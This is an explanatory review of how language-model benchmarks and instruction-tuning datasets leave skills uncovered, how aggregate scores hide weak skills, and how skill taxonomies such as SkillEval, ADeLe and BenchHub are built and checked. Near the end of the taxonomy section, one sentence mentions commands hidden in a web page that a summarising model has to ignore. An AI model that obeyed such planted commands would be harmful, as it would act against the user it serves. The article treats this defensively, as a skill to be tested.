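# Skill coverage gaps in language-model benchmarks and instruction-tuning datasets, and the weak skills they hide

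## What benchmarks and instruction-tuning datasets cover, and how an average hides a weak skill

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many benchmarks mix questions that test very different abilities and report one average over all of them, called the aggregate score. An instruction-tuning dataset is a collection of requests with good answers, which developers use to train a language model further so that it follows instructions. Either can leave out an ability that belongs in it, or include so few examples of it that they have little effect. A model can therefore be poor at a skill the benchmark claims to cover and still score well. If the training data has the same gap, the model may never have had a chance to improve at that skill.

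### Items, training examples and skill labels

BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a benchmark that combines many kinds of task. In one question, Teressa lies, Willian says Teressa lies, Jamey says Willian lies, Ryan says Jamey lies, and Kandi says Ryan lies. The model has to decide whether Kandi tells the truth. Willian is right about Teressa, so Jamey is lying, which means Ryan is right and Kandi is lying. Other BBH questions ask the model to judge what caused an event or to work out where objects are after a series of swaps.

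A skill is an ability used to answer an item, and a skill label is the name given to it. In *SkillEval*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model name the skills behind 9,523 items from five benchmarks, then merged the names into 100 groups. The liar puzzle fell into a group of 1,880 items about the truthfulness of nested statements. Other groups cover the quadratic formula, the structure of organic molecules and limits on word count. A skill taxonomy organises these labels, usually from broad to specific, such as mathematics, then algebra, then the quadratic formula.

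Labels can also show how much of a skill an item demands. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate every item from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales. Their example is a classic psychology puzzle in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. The puzzle may demand level 4 in understanding other minds and level 0 in quantitative reasoning.

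A training example might ask for a three-line notice about a lost cat, all in lower case, with the word "reward" used twice. The answer could be: "lost near mill lane: grey cat, white paws / reward for her safe return / call anna any evening, the reward is real". Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce that text. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't need a sample answer. The model writes its own notice, a short program checks it for line count, capitals and uses of "reward", and training makes the model more likely to produce notices that pass.

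The RLVR data in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which documents a family of language models, falls into six domains: code, mathematics, tool use, instruction following, reasoning and knowledge. Instruction following makes up 19% of one of the two mixes, or 49,500 prompts. Software can check all of it, since it consists of rules about form, output in a fixed data structure, and a small calendar-scheduling task. RLVR thus tends to create its own gap in skills that are hard to check automatically. For example, it is much harder for a program to confirm that a letter declining an invitation is kind than to confirm that it has two sentences.

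### Coverage, balance and content validity

Coverage is the share of skills in a taxonomy for which a dataset has at least a chosen number of examples. Arda and colleagues count a skill as covered if at least one item has its label, so their five benchmarks together cover all 100 skills. But 36 of those skills have fewer than ten items, so a threshold of ten would lower coverage to 64%.

Balance is how evenly the examples are spread over the skills the dataset covers. The same collection is badly unbalanced, because BBH supplies 5,761 of the 9,523 items. Despite its size, BBH adds only one skill to the 98 out of 100 already covered by three smaller benchmarks on competition mathematics (MATH), explicit formatting instructions (IFEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

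A coverage gap is a skill within a dataset's stated purpose that is absent from the dataset or has too few examples to judge or teach it. A chemistry exam without Swahili has no gap, because testing Swahili is not its purpose. People can disagree about whether a gap exists when a dataset's purpose is described in more than one way. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a widely cited index that this testing company computes from nine evaluations. The company states that the index is primarily in English, and it tests 16 languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese, in a separate ranking that has no weight in the index. By that description, the index has no language gap. But the company also recommends the index as a synthesis of "overall language model intelligence", and for that purpose nearly every language is missing.

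Content validity, a term from educational testing, is the degree to which a test's items represent all the important parts of what the test is meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use it as one of several criteria in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. To establish content validity, the test's makers first define the domain. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond explain that for school tests this definition lists both the content areas and the kinds of thinking the test should cover. Experts then judge the items against that list. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) illustrates the procedure with a depression questionnaire, whose makers would list every symptom in the diagnostic manuals and then ask a panel how well the questions represent them.

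*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American associations AERA, APA and NCME, uses the term "construct underrepresentation" for a test's failure to cover part of its domain. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) criticises an extreme case, in which studies use one moral dilemma to represent all ethical reasoning. Repeating such a test does not fix the problem, because a benchmark can return the same score every time and still miss part of what it is meant to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes this point about reliability in general.

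### What the average does with a weak skill

When each item belongs to exactly one skill and all items count equally, the aggregate score obeys a simple identity:

score = sum over skills of (share of items × accuracy on the skill)

In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) write benchmark accuracy as an average over subdomains, each weighted by its share of the items. For example, a hypothetical benchmark might have 1,000 items and the stated purpose of testing four skills.

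| Skill | Items | Share | Accuracy | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 60% | 90% | 54 points |
| B | 350 | 35% | 80% | 28 points |
| C | 50 | 5% | 20% | 1 point |
| D | 0 | 0% | unknown | 0 points |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% | | 83% |

The model scores 83% overall but fails four out of five items on C. That makes C a weak skill, one on which a model does markedly worse than its average score suggests. If the developers then raise accuracy on C to 90%, the overall score rises by 3.5 points to 86.5%, a gain that a slightly better result on A could also have produced. Accuracy on D has no effect on the score, whether it is 0% or 100%. If it is 10%, the equal-weight average over the four skills, before the improvement to C, is 50%.

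The 50% is no more objective than the 83%. Its equal weights assume that D matters as much as A, which is false for a user who never needs D. The 83% involves no judgment about how much each skill matters, because its weights usually reflect how many questions of each kind somebody could collect.

Other formulas lower the overall score when results are uneven. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a harder successor to BBH, reports an adjusted harmonic mean, which low values pull down sharply. In the invented example, the ordinary harmonic mean of A, B and C is about 41%, against 63% for their equal-weight average. The harmonic mean makes the weakness in C easier to see, but it can't reveal anything about D, whose accuracy hasn't been measured.

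HLE-Diamond has 1,000 difficult questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 got 78% on the reasoning half and 58% on the knowledge half, for a total of 68%. GPT-6 Astra got 78% and 50%, for a total of 64%. The four-point difference between the totals comes entirely from knowledge, but a reader who saw only the totals might conclude that Opus is better at reasoning.

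Weights that aren't based on item counts can hide a weak skill in the same way. In November 2026 a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, ranked second on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, according to the company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). At its maximum effort setting, the model also had a hallucination rate of 59%, a measure of how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer to a factual question. Avoiding such guesses counts for 5% of the index, so cutting the rate to zero would raise the index score by only about three points. Artificial Analysis publishes the rate alongside the index, but nobody could infer it from the model's rank.

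Scores can also vary widely within a single subject. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier breakdown of the MATH benchmark in which the overall score was 54%, but topic scores ranged from 27% to 74%. Separate scores like these make up a skill profile.

A profile can be misread in two ways. First, a low score may reflect hard items rather than a weak model. The leading models generally find the knowledge half of HLE-Diamond harder, so Opus's 58% there doesn't indicate a weakness specific to Opus. Second, many items need several skills at once, so they don't divide by skill as the identity assumes. Arda and colleagues describe a BBH problem about people trading books, which requires following a sequence of events and tracking who holds what. Models that had mastered both skills solved it 74% of the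 time, while models with only one solved it 33% or 22% of the time, depending on the skill. When a model with only one of the skills fails the item, its score drops for both, including the one it has.

### Four ways in which coverage fails

An absent skill is the hardest gap to notice because it produces no bad results. Labelling the items more finely will not reveal it. The 100 skills in *SkillEval* come from the items themselves, so the list cannot contain a skill that no item tests. Finding D requires a list from another source, such as a curriculum, a diagnostic manual or a record of what users ask for.

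When a benchmark has too few items on a skill, a weakness in that skill lowers the overall score only slightly. Uzunoğlu and colleagues give the example of a biology benchmark with little microbiology, where a model that is weak in microbiology but strong elsewhere gets a good overall score. Breaking the score down by skill helps only up to a point, because with fifty items the margin of error around C's 20% is about eleven points either way, and with ten items it is far larger.

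A skill can also have hundreds of items that are all easy, or all in one format. Counting labels does not reveal this, so coverage and balance can look excellent. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators and whose questions often end up in benchmarks. Its problems use numbers that a person can work with by hand, so a high score does not predict performance on larger numbers. Format can also make a score misleading. Of the 445 benchmarks Bean and colleagues review, 18.5% use only multiple choice, and a model that guesses among four options can expect to score 25%. Zhou and colleagues find that many benchmarks lack a range of difficulty on the abilities they were designed to measure.

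Skill labels can also be wrong. Three annotators with engineering degrees checked 780 pairings of skill and question from *SkillEval* and accepted 83.6% of them by majority vote, so they rejected about one in six. Even an example printed in the paper looks doubtful. The group for word-count limits includes a request for an all-lower-case post that uses the word "story" at least twice, which sets no length. Errors at this rate matter most for skills with few items. If eight of the fifty items under C really belonged to A, and the model answered them at A's rate of 90%, its score on C would appear to be 31% instead of 20%. In the worst case, every item under a label tests something else, so a skill that looks covered isn't tested at all.

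### When the training data has the same gap

Instruction-tuning datasets can fail in all these ways. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) uses a taxonomy of 60 command-level skills to compare SFT datasets for models that operate a computer by typing commands. The narrow dataset has many examples of navigating the file system and writing files but almost none of running programs or installing software, both of which the diverse dataset covers. Someone who knew only that the narrow dataset consisted of terminal sessions could easily assume that it covered all the skills the job requires.

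A gap does more harm when the training data and the benchmark share it. If only the benchmark lacks D, the model may still have learned D in training, but developers won't know how well. If only the training data lacks D, the benchmark has a fair chance of exposing the failure, and developers can add examples. If both lack D, the model isn't taught the skill and the benchmark doesn't reveal the weakness.

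A gap in a benchmark can help create the same gap in training data, because developers often choose the data by its effect on a score. In the invented example, a ten-point gain in accuracy on A raises the score by six points, while the same gain raises it by half a point on C and not at all on D. A team with a limited budget that follows the score will spend it on A, even if no one on the team has decided that D is unimportant.

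A model may still be good at a skill that its instruction-tuning data lacks. It may have learned the skill from the text it was trained on before instruction tuning, or through transfer, which is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. Transfer has limits, though. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on skills one at a time barely changed models' performance on problems that required many switches between skills. Researchers can check whether a missing skill is weak with a held-out skill test, which uses kinds of task they deliberately kept out of training. *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026) applies SFT and then reinforcement learning to six domains with verifiable answers, and includes three open-ended domains, among them creative writing, only in the evaluation.

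The evidence therefore needs to show how large the gaps are in the benchmarks and datasets that people actually use, and how often those gaps hide a real weakness. Sorting benchmark items and training examples with a good taxonomy can measure the gaps. Finding the weaknesses requires testing models on the neglected skills, and attributing a weakness to the training data also requires training comparable models with and without examples of that skill.

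## How a skill taxonomy is built and checked

Any measure of coverage depends on the list of skills it uses. Almost every benchmark looks complete when the list has a single entry for reasoning, but many would show gaps if it had separate entries for causal arguments, analogies and syllogisms. The reliability of a claim that a skill is missing therefore depends on both the list and the labels that match items to skills.

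Early lists mostly sorted tasks rather than skills. Contributors to BIG-bench, the 2022 collection that BBH comes from, labeled their own tasks with keywords such as "common sense". Super-NaturalInstructions, from the same year, sorted 1,616 tasks into 76 types, such as translation and question answering. A type like question answering describes the form of a task, so two tasks of that type may share no skills.

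Newer skill lists come from theories of human thinking, from test items, or from scales that grade how much of an ability each item demands. BenchHub instead applies ready-made labels to existing benchmark questions, CDT and instruction tagging do something similar for training data, and Bohacek and colleagues use concepts they find inside a model.

### A list from theory

In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), Fang, Wo and colleagues at Fudan University took their taxonomy from research on human cognition. It has 14 domains and 91 subskills in three layers. The "primitive" layer contains perception, attention and memory. The middle layer contains reasoning, emotion, theory of mind (working out what others believe and want), semantics (what words and sentences mean) and pragmatics (what a speaker means by them in context). The top layer contains metacognition, social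 reasoning, planning, creativity, cultural competence and moral reasoning.

The team built the taxonomy in four phases. They began by collecting abilities that recur in psychology and neuroscience textbooks. Ten research assistants then searched fifty years of theoretical and assessment literature, which the team used to refine definitions and find subskills. In the third phase, the team kept, merged or dropped candidates and assigned the domains to layers. Finally, they rewrote the definitions in terms of behaviour observable in a model and added rules against false matches. "Attention", for instance, also names a component of language models' neural networks, and a paper about that component is not evidence about the ability to ignore distractions.

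Fang and colleagues layered the abilities by how early each develops in children and whether other abilities rely on it, giving more weight to reliance when the two conflicted. Moral reasoning sits above theory of mind because judging an act often means judging what the person believed and intended. All this evidence comes from humans, and they state that their process does not independently validate the dependencies. These may not carry over to language models. The paper starts by observing that models can do well on hard multi-step problems and still fail at counting, which would be surprising if the advanced abilities rested on the basic ones.

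To show the taxonomy in use, the team applied it to research papers from four large AI conferences between 2023 and 2025. Three language models screened 31,505 papers and labelled the 15,934 that had language models as a central subject. A fourth model decided when the three disagreed too much. Semantics was a direct object of study in 22.3% of these papers and reasoning in 21.3%. Six domains each appeared in fewer than 2%: social reasoning (1.8%), emotion (1.0%), theory of mind (0.7%), moral reasoning and cultural competence (0.6% each), and creativity (0.5%, or 75 papers). At least 28% of the papers had no domain as a direct object of study. Excluding those would raise social reasoning above 2%, but all six domains would still be rare.

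In the median domain, 97.9% of papers study the most common subskill, but this figure overstates how narrow the research is, because a paper can have several subskill labels. In semantics, the top subskill appears in 91.4% of papers, but the next two appear in 86.8% and 84.6%, so research in that domain isn't narrow. Some top subskills are also nearly synonymous with their domain, such as "creative ideation capacity", which all 75 creativity papers study. The rarity of other subskills is better evidence of narrowness. Every paper on moral reasoning covers moral judgement, but only 20% cover the motivation to act on it and 11% cover acting on it.

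As a check, two cognitive scientists labelled 50 papers by domain. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so trained people can tell the domains apart fairly well. The figure doesn't measure how well the experts agreed with the models that produced the map, or how reliably anyone can label the 91 subskills. Unless the sample favoured the six rare domains, it would have included only one or two papers from all of them combined.

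A more basic limit is that the map counts papers, not test items. A paper that introduces a thousand questions about moral dilemmas counts the same as one that studies moral judgement with ten. The map is therefore good evidence of what researchers at these conferences choose to study, but it can't show how many questions in a given benchmark require theory of mind.

### A list from the items

Arda and colleagues started from the test items, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label each of the 9,523 items with two to four skills. The model was also given the names of each item's benchmark and subtask. They instructed it to write phrases that join a mental process to a subject, such as "factoring polynomials over the integers", and not to use catch-alls like "problem solving" or any label that would fit more than 15% of a benchmark's items. This produced 13,276 different phrases.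 A second model turned each phrase into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm merged the closest phrases until 100 groups remained.

Merging brought back some of the vagueness that the instructions were meant to prevent. The group for the liar puzzles contains 32% of all BBH items. The group named after the quadratic formula has 451 items, and neither of the two printed examples requires the formula. One asks for the domain of √(√(x² − 16) − 3), which reduces to x² ≥ 25. The other asks for the greatest value of (a + b)/a when a is between −6 and −2 and b is between 3 and 5, and reasoning about fractions gives ½. The group seems to cover school algebra more generally, so a model that scores low on it may still be good at the quadratic formula.

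Three human annotators checked 780 skill labels, covering up to ten items per skill, and accepted 83.6% of the labels. Their kappa was 0.715, so they mostly agreed on which labels were wrong. But they saw revised, more descriptive skill names, and they judged only whether an item needed the skill it was labelled with, not whether the labelling model had missed other skills. Missing labels can make a benchmark appear to have a gap that isn't there.

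Another experiment suggests that many items have more than one defensible set of labels. On 2,470 mathematics and science items, Arda and colleagues compared the labels the model gave with and without a worked solution. The two sets shared 37% of their words, compared with 73% for two separate runs without the solution. A different model compared the sets without being told which was which, and favored neither overall. Clustering may remove some of the difference, since phrases with different words can end up in the same group.

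With the groups in place, Arda and colleagues made a table with one row per item and one column per skill, containing a 1 where the item needs the skill and a 0 elsewhere. They combined it with the answers of 3,811 models to estimate how far each model had mastered each skill:

chance of a correct answer = σ( f( α · (θ − d) · q ) )

Here θ is the model's mastery of each skill and d is the item's difficulty on each skill, all between 0 and 1. The item's row in the table, q, removes every skill that the item doesn't need. α is a single number that measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, f is a small neural network, and σ turns its output into a probability. The network's weights can't be negative, so greater mastery never lowers the predicted chance of success.

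When Arda and colleagues trained the system five times from different random starting points, the estimates for each skill correlated at 0.96 on average between runs. Estimates from a rival method with unnamed dimensions correlated at about zero, and at no more than 0.43 after they were rotated to line up. However, all five runs used the same table of items and skills, so the 0.96 does not show whether a different prompt or clustering method would produce the same 100 skills. Arda and colleagues leave that question to future work.

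The researchers settled on 100 groups largely because people can still read and name that many. They tried seven sizes from 50 to 500 groups, and all predicted about equally well which items a model would get right, with an AUC between 0.716 and 0.721. AUC is the probability that a correct answer gets a higher prediction than an incorrect one, and guessing gives 0.5.

### What one item proves

Arda and colleagues count a skill as covered if at least one item is labeled with it. By that count, MATH and IFEval together cover 87 of the 100 skills. But at the error rate the annotators found, if a skill has only one labeled item, there is about a one-in-six chance that the label is wrong and no item tests the skill.

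Even a correctly labeled item may not test the skill it is labeled with. One IFEval item is labeled with word-count limits and a skill called Urdu dialogue adaptation. Models that had mastered word counts but not the Urdu skill got it right 97% of the time, and models with both skills got it right 93% of the time. This is probably because IFEval's scoring programs check form, so models don't lose the point for poor Urdu. Yet this item would be enough to count IFEval as covering Urdu dialogue.

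Two benchmarks can also share a skill label without testing quite the same thing. Arda and colleagues estimated each model's mastery of skills from MATH, BBH and GPQA alone, then used the estimates to choose a model for each IFEval question. The chosen models answered 41.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 43.7% for models picked at random and 73.1% for the strongest single model. They did this poorly even though about 77% of IFEval's items involve only skills that the other three benchmarks cover.

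The 100 skills may not add much to the categories the benchmarks already had. Strong models tend to be strong at most things, so Arda and colleagues controlled for overall accuracy when they tested whether mastery of a skill predicted accuracy on new items for that skill. The correlation was 0.35, but it was still 0.22 when they shuffled the skill labels within each benchmark. With the unshuffled labels, it fell to 0.021 when they controlled instead for accuracy on each of the benchmarks' 38 subtasks. The skill labels therefore added almost nothing to predictions based on subtask scores. This may be partly because the labelling model saw the name of the subtask with every item. The labels could still be useful for comparing benchmarks that have different subtasks.

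### When a small model beats the best one

Arda and colleagues also report that on 723 of 1,905 test items (38%), at least one model with no more than 13 billion parameters was right and the strongest model was wrong. These cases, which they call "weak-beats-strong" inversions, occur in 41 of the 100 skills and look like direct evidence of hidden weak skills.

The strongest model got 61.6% of the items right and missed about 732. At least one small model solved each of the missed items, except for nine. All nine were in MATH, one of the five benchmarks.

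Chance could produce much of this. GPQA questions have four options, so if twenty models guess at random on a question, the probability that at least one is right is over 99%, and the study has thousands of models. The figure of 723 is therefore little more than the strongest model's error count, and it could be nearly as high even if no small model had any special strength. To show a real strength, the same small model would have to beat the strongest model on many items for the same skill.

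There is better evidence in the same experiment. For comparison, Arda and colleagues tested a method that ranks every model on a single scale of ability and always uses the one at the top. This was a different model from the one with the best average on the training items. The two were half a point apart overall, but their results differed much more on individual benchmarks. (MuSR, the smallest but one, tests multi-step reasoning about short stories.)

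| Benchmark | Test items | Model with the best average | Model at the top of the single scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 264 | 37.5% | 53.0% |
| BBH | 1,159 | 71.6% | 69.0% |
| GPQA | 246 | 37.0% | 40.2% |
| MuSR | 136 | 52.9% | 41.9% |
| IFEval | 100 | 81.0% | 68.0% |
| All | 1,905 | 61.6% | 61.1% |

The difference on MATH is too large to be due to chance. The differences on MuSR and IFEval are less certain because there are so few items. In this case, the average hid a large weakness in mathematics, and separating the scores by benchmark was enough to find it without a taxonomy of 100 skills.

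### A list of graded demands

Zhou and colleagues replace yes-or-no labels with levels. Their collection of rated items, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), uses 18 scales. *Nature* published the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. Eleven of the scales measure cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five measure knowledge. The other two measure how unusual an item is and how long it takes, which can make it harder without requiring more ability. For example, getting ten easy sums all right is harder than getting one right, but it doesn't require better arithmetic.

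Each scale has a written rubric with three example items at every level. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. Five people also rated a sample, and their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 is perfect. After they settled their differences, GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86. This check is more demanding than asking people to accept or reject a proposed label, because rating every item on every scale can reveal demands that GPT-4o missed as well as ones it wrongly assigned.

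Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to check whether benchmarks test what their makers claim. In their terms, a benchmark lacks sensitivity if its range of difficulty is too narrow on the ability it is supposed to measure, and lacks specificity if it also makes heavy demands on other abilities. A set of questions from civil service examinations is meant to test logical reasoning, but it also requires considerable competence on nearly every other scale except spatial reasoning and verbal expression, so a model could fail it without being bad at logic. The reasoning part of LiveBench, which is meant to test logic and spatial reasoning, has a similar problem.

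The evidence on sensitivity is weaker for three benchmarks of reasoning about time (TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA). Zhou and colleagues find that these benchmarks have a narrow range of demands in that area, but none of the 18 scales measures it. The ratings can show that the items make similar demands on logic or comprehension, but not directly how much the items vary in their demands on reasoning about time.

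Specificity is also a matter of degree. Every logic question requires some reading, so no benchmark can make demands on only one skill. The other demands matter only if they are high enough to cause failures. Zhou and colleagues therefore estimate a model's ability on one scale using only items on which no other demand is higher than the one they are measuring. They define ability as the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, about 3,800 items met this condition for knowledge of natural science, and its estimated ability was 4.3.

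An estimate like this depends much less on the mix of questions than average accuracy does. The model answered 62% of those 3,800 items correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 questions would lower that average to below 40%, but the estimated ability would still be 4.3.

The ratings also help predict results on unfamiliar tests. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict from a question's ratings whether a given language model would answer it correctly. On benchmarks left out of training, it achieved an average AUC of 0.75, against 0.69 for a language model trained to make the same prediction from the question's text. This is good evidence that the scales capture something about what makes questions hard, but six of them predicted about as well as all 18, so the result doesn't show that 18 is the right number.

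ADeLe has few good items at level 5 or above, which is a growing problem. OpenAI's o1, the best of the 15 models in the study, already had abilities above 5 on some scales, and current models are much stronger. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics that would rate the hardest items from 5 to 10 and beyond without changing the existing ratings.

### Detail, cost and what each list leaves out

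| | Fang and colleagues | Arda and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | 14 domains, 91 subskills | 100 skills, present or absent | 18 scales with levels from 0 to 5+ |
| What they labelled | 15,934 papers | 9,523 items | 16,108 items |
| Evidence of consistency | Two experts agreed at 0.70 | Mastery estimates correlated at 0.96 with the labels fixed | Model and human consensus agreed at 0.86 |
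| Labelling work | Three models per paper, a fourth for disputes | One request to a small model per item | 18 ratings per item |
| Left out by design | Differences between languages or school subjects | Anything the five benchmarks don't test | Differences between languages, behavioural tendencies, images |

The consistency figures aren't comparable because each measures something different. Nobody has shown for any of the three that a second team starting from the same material would arrive at the same list.

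How detailed a taxonomy should be depends partly on how many test items are available. Before merging, the 13,276 phrases in *SkillEval* had about two items each, far too few to estimate a model's accuracy on any of them. Estimating an accuracy near 50% to within ten percentage points either way takes about a hundred items. Testing each of Fang and colleagues' 91 subskills that precisely would take about 9,100 items if each item tested only one subskill. With fewer items, a coarser list gives more reliable scores, but each score averages over more skills and can hide a weak one. Even with levels, some scales in ADeLe have few usable items, because although every item is rated on every scale, an ability estimate uses only the items on which no other demand is higher. A scale can also be too broad. ADeLe has a single scale for knowledge of natural science, so strength in physics could hide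 weakness in biology.

Once a list of skills exists, applying it to a new benchmark takes little time. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) reused 16 of the ADeLe scales to choose small, representative samples of large benchmarks. Producing the graded ratings at first took 16 requests to GPT-4o for every item. The team then trained a small predictor to imitate GPT-4o's ratings in a single pass, and it labelled all six benchmarks on a public leaderboard in under 20 minutes. The mastery estimates in *SkillEval* are harder to produce because they depend on 36 million recorded answers from thousands of models.

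The *SkillEval* list omits skills that its five benchmarks don't test. Arda and colleagues name several: reasoning in other languages, tool use, finding information in long documents, safety and open-ended writing. Lists based on theory have gaps too. Neither the 14 domains nor the 18 scales distinguish English from Swahili, so a Swahili translation of an English test would get almost the same labels, even if a model scored far lower on it.

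The list also omits behavioural tendencies, and adding more abilities doesn't fix that. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that a tendency can be too strong or too weak, whereas more of an ability is never worse. They give the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, but a very cautious model takes the first and a reckless one takes the third. Because a single demand level can't represent both kinds of failure, they give each item a lower and an upper limit on a scale from −3 to +3 and expect the model to succeed if its tendency lies between them.

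Skill lists made in different ways can still support each other. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the benchmarks in ADeLe require no understanding of other minds, and they had only about 300 items to estimate that ability. Fang and colleagues found that 0.7% of papers directly studied theory of mind. Because one team rated test questions and the other classified research, their agreement is some evidence of a gap. But both lists draw on human psychology, so both may omit skills that are missing from that field. For example, a language model that summarises a web page for someone has to ignore any commands hidden in the page's text, a skill that writers of textbooks on human cognition have had little reason to list.

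## What inspections of benchmark content have found

Inspecting the tests is the most direct way to find coverage gaps, but in the early years of large language models, a gap often existed simply because nobody had given the model the test. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) showed this with a table of 30 prominent models and 16 scenarios, compiled by looking for published results for each model on each scenario. Each scenario combined a task, a type of text and a language, such as summarising news in English.

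Before the HELM project, the average model had results for 17.9% of the project's 16 test scenarios, or about three, and several scenarios had no results for any model. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no test datasets in common. The HELM team then ran the tests themselves and raised the average to 96.0%. Technical problems with some models account for the remaining gap.

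The 17.9% figure depends on which 16 scenarios were chosen. All of them were in English, so testing every model on every scenario would still have left out all other languages. The team acknowledged this, and they had listed the scenarios they would ideally cover before choosing which to include, so readers could see what was missing.

HELM also exposed weaknesses by measuring more than accuracy. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, scored 72.6% on questions about stories, the third-best result. Its score fell to 38.9% after small changes to the text, such as added typos.

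### How benchmark makers choose their questions

The review by Bean and colleagues covers a later period, 2018 to 2024, when the number of benchmarks grew quickly. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini removed most of those that didn't introduce a suitable benchmark. A team of 29 expert reviewers then read the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each one, they recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, where its items came from and how its makers scored the answers. They worked from the articles rather than every item, so the review is better evidence of how people design benchmarks than of what the benchmarks contain.

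Among the topics the article singles out, reasoning was the most common (18.5% of the benchmarks), followed by alignment (8.1%) and code generation (5.7%). In 61.2% of cases, the makers defined what they were measuring as a combination of abilities. For example, one benchmark describes the ability to act as an agent as recognising what a user wants, staying aligned and producing structured output.

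Most benchmark makers score at least some subsets of items separately, which can reveal a weak skill that a composite score would hide. The reviewers recorded 363 benchmarks that do this and 91 that don't. (The answers add up to slightly more than 445.) The makers' own papers therefore often contain the breakdown a reader needs, even if a leaderboard shows only the average. However, only 16.0% of the benchmarks use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers usually have to work out for themselves whether a low score on a small subset could be due to chance.

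Convenience sampling, or taking items from whatever source is easy to obtain, is a common cause of gaps. Bean and colleagues report that 12.3% of benchmarks relied on it entirely and "another 27.0%" used it alongside other methods, a total of 39.3%. Elsewhere in the article, they give 27.0% as the share that used it at all. The true share is therefore between about a quarter and two-fifths, if the reviewers classified the benchmarks correctly. More than half (55.2%) used at least some targeted sampling, in which the makers define the range of possible tasks and deliberately choose items within it.

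Benchmarks that reuse problems from AIME are convenience samples. The competition forbids calculators, so its problems tend to use small numbers. Benchmark makers could test larger numbers too by first deciding what range of sizes to cover and then choosing problems from across that range.

The review is good evidence that composite definitions and convenience sampling are common, but its exact percentages are less reliable. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the articles, and their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) averaged 0.524 across 30 questions. Agreement was 0.378 on whether a definition was composite and only 0.122 on the sampling method. The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies released without submitting them to a conference.

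### What is inside 54 benchmarks

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with 839,000 items in ten languages and a focus on English and Korean. BenchHub labels each benchmark by its task, its answer format, and whether it requires tools such as a web browser. It labels each item by its subject, the skill it needs, and whether it concerns a particular culture. There are six broad subjects and 64 narrow ones, but only three skills: knowledge, reasoning, and "value/alignment", which covers value judgments, opinions and behaviour. BenchHub therefore gives much more detail about gaps in subjects than about gaps in skills.

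The team trained a small language model to label the items. On 307 items from benchmarks that already had similar categories, it was right about the subject 87.1% of the time, the skill 96.7% and cultural focus 98.6%. The subject test was lenient, because the model could assign several subjects and only one had to match. The team later asked a person to check a harder sample, in which every item had at least two subject labels, for wrong and missing labels. The model's F1 score, which penalises both kinds of error and has a maximum of 1, was 0.835 for broad subjects and 0.754 for narrow ones. A separate version for ten languages identified the narrow subject correctly for 80% of Dutch items but only 61% of Swahili items, so its results for Swahili tests are less reliable.

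BenchHub compared the labels with each benchmark's stated subjects and found that 65.1% of the English items fell outside them. For example, ToolBench, which tests whether a model can call software tools, includes items about old basketball rosters. BenchHub presents this as an opportunity, since researchers may find questions on a neglected subject in a benchmark with an unrelated name.

But an item can mention a subject without testing it. ToolBench scores the model's tool calls, so its basketball items barely test knowledge of sport. The 65.1% also mostly reflects large benchmarks. ToolBench and BBQ, a test of social bias, supply 135,612 of the roughly 251,000 items in the team's list of English datasets. Labelling errors probably matter less. When the team simulated the labelling model's usual mistakes on as many as 30% of the items, the figure rose only to about 69%.

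Benchmarks with similar aims can also contain very different questions. People use Chatbot Arena, MMLU and MixEval to measure general ability. Chatbot Arena collects users' own questions and their votes on the answers, MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and MixEval combines questions from existing benchmarks to resemble what users ask. Humanities and social science make up 25.5% of Chatbot Arena but more than half of both MMLU and MixEval.

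Less than 0.30% of MixEval's items are labelled as involving values or alignment. This figure is approximate because the labelling model gets the skill wrong for about 3% of items. Even if all the mislabelled items were about values or alignment, such questions would make up less than 4% of MixEval, so a model could handle them badly with almost no effect on its score.

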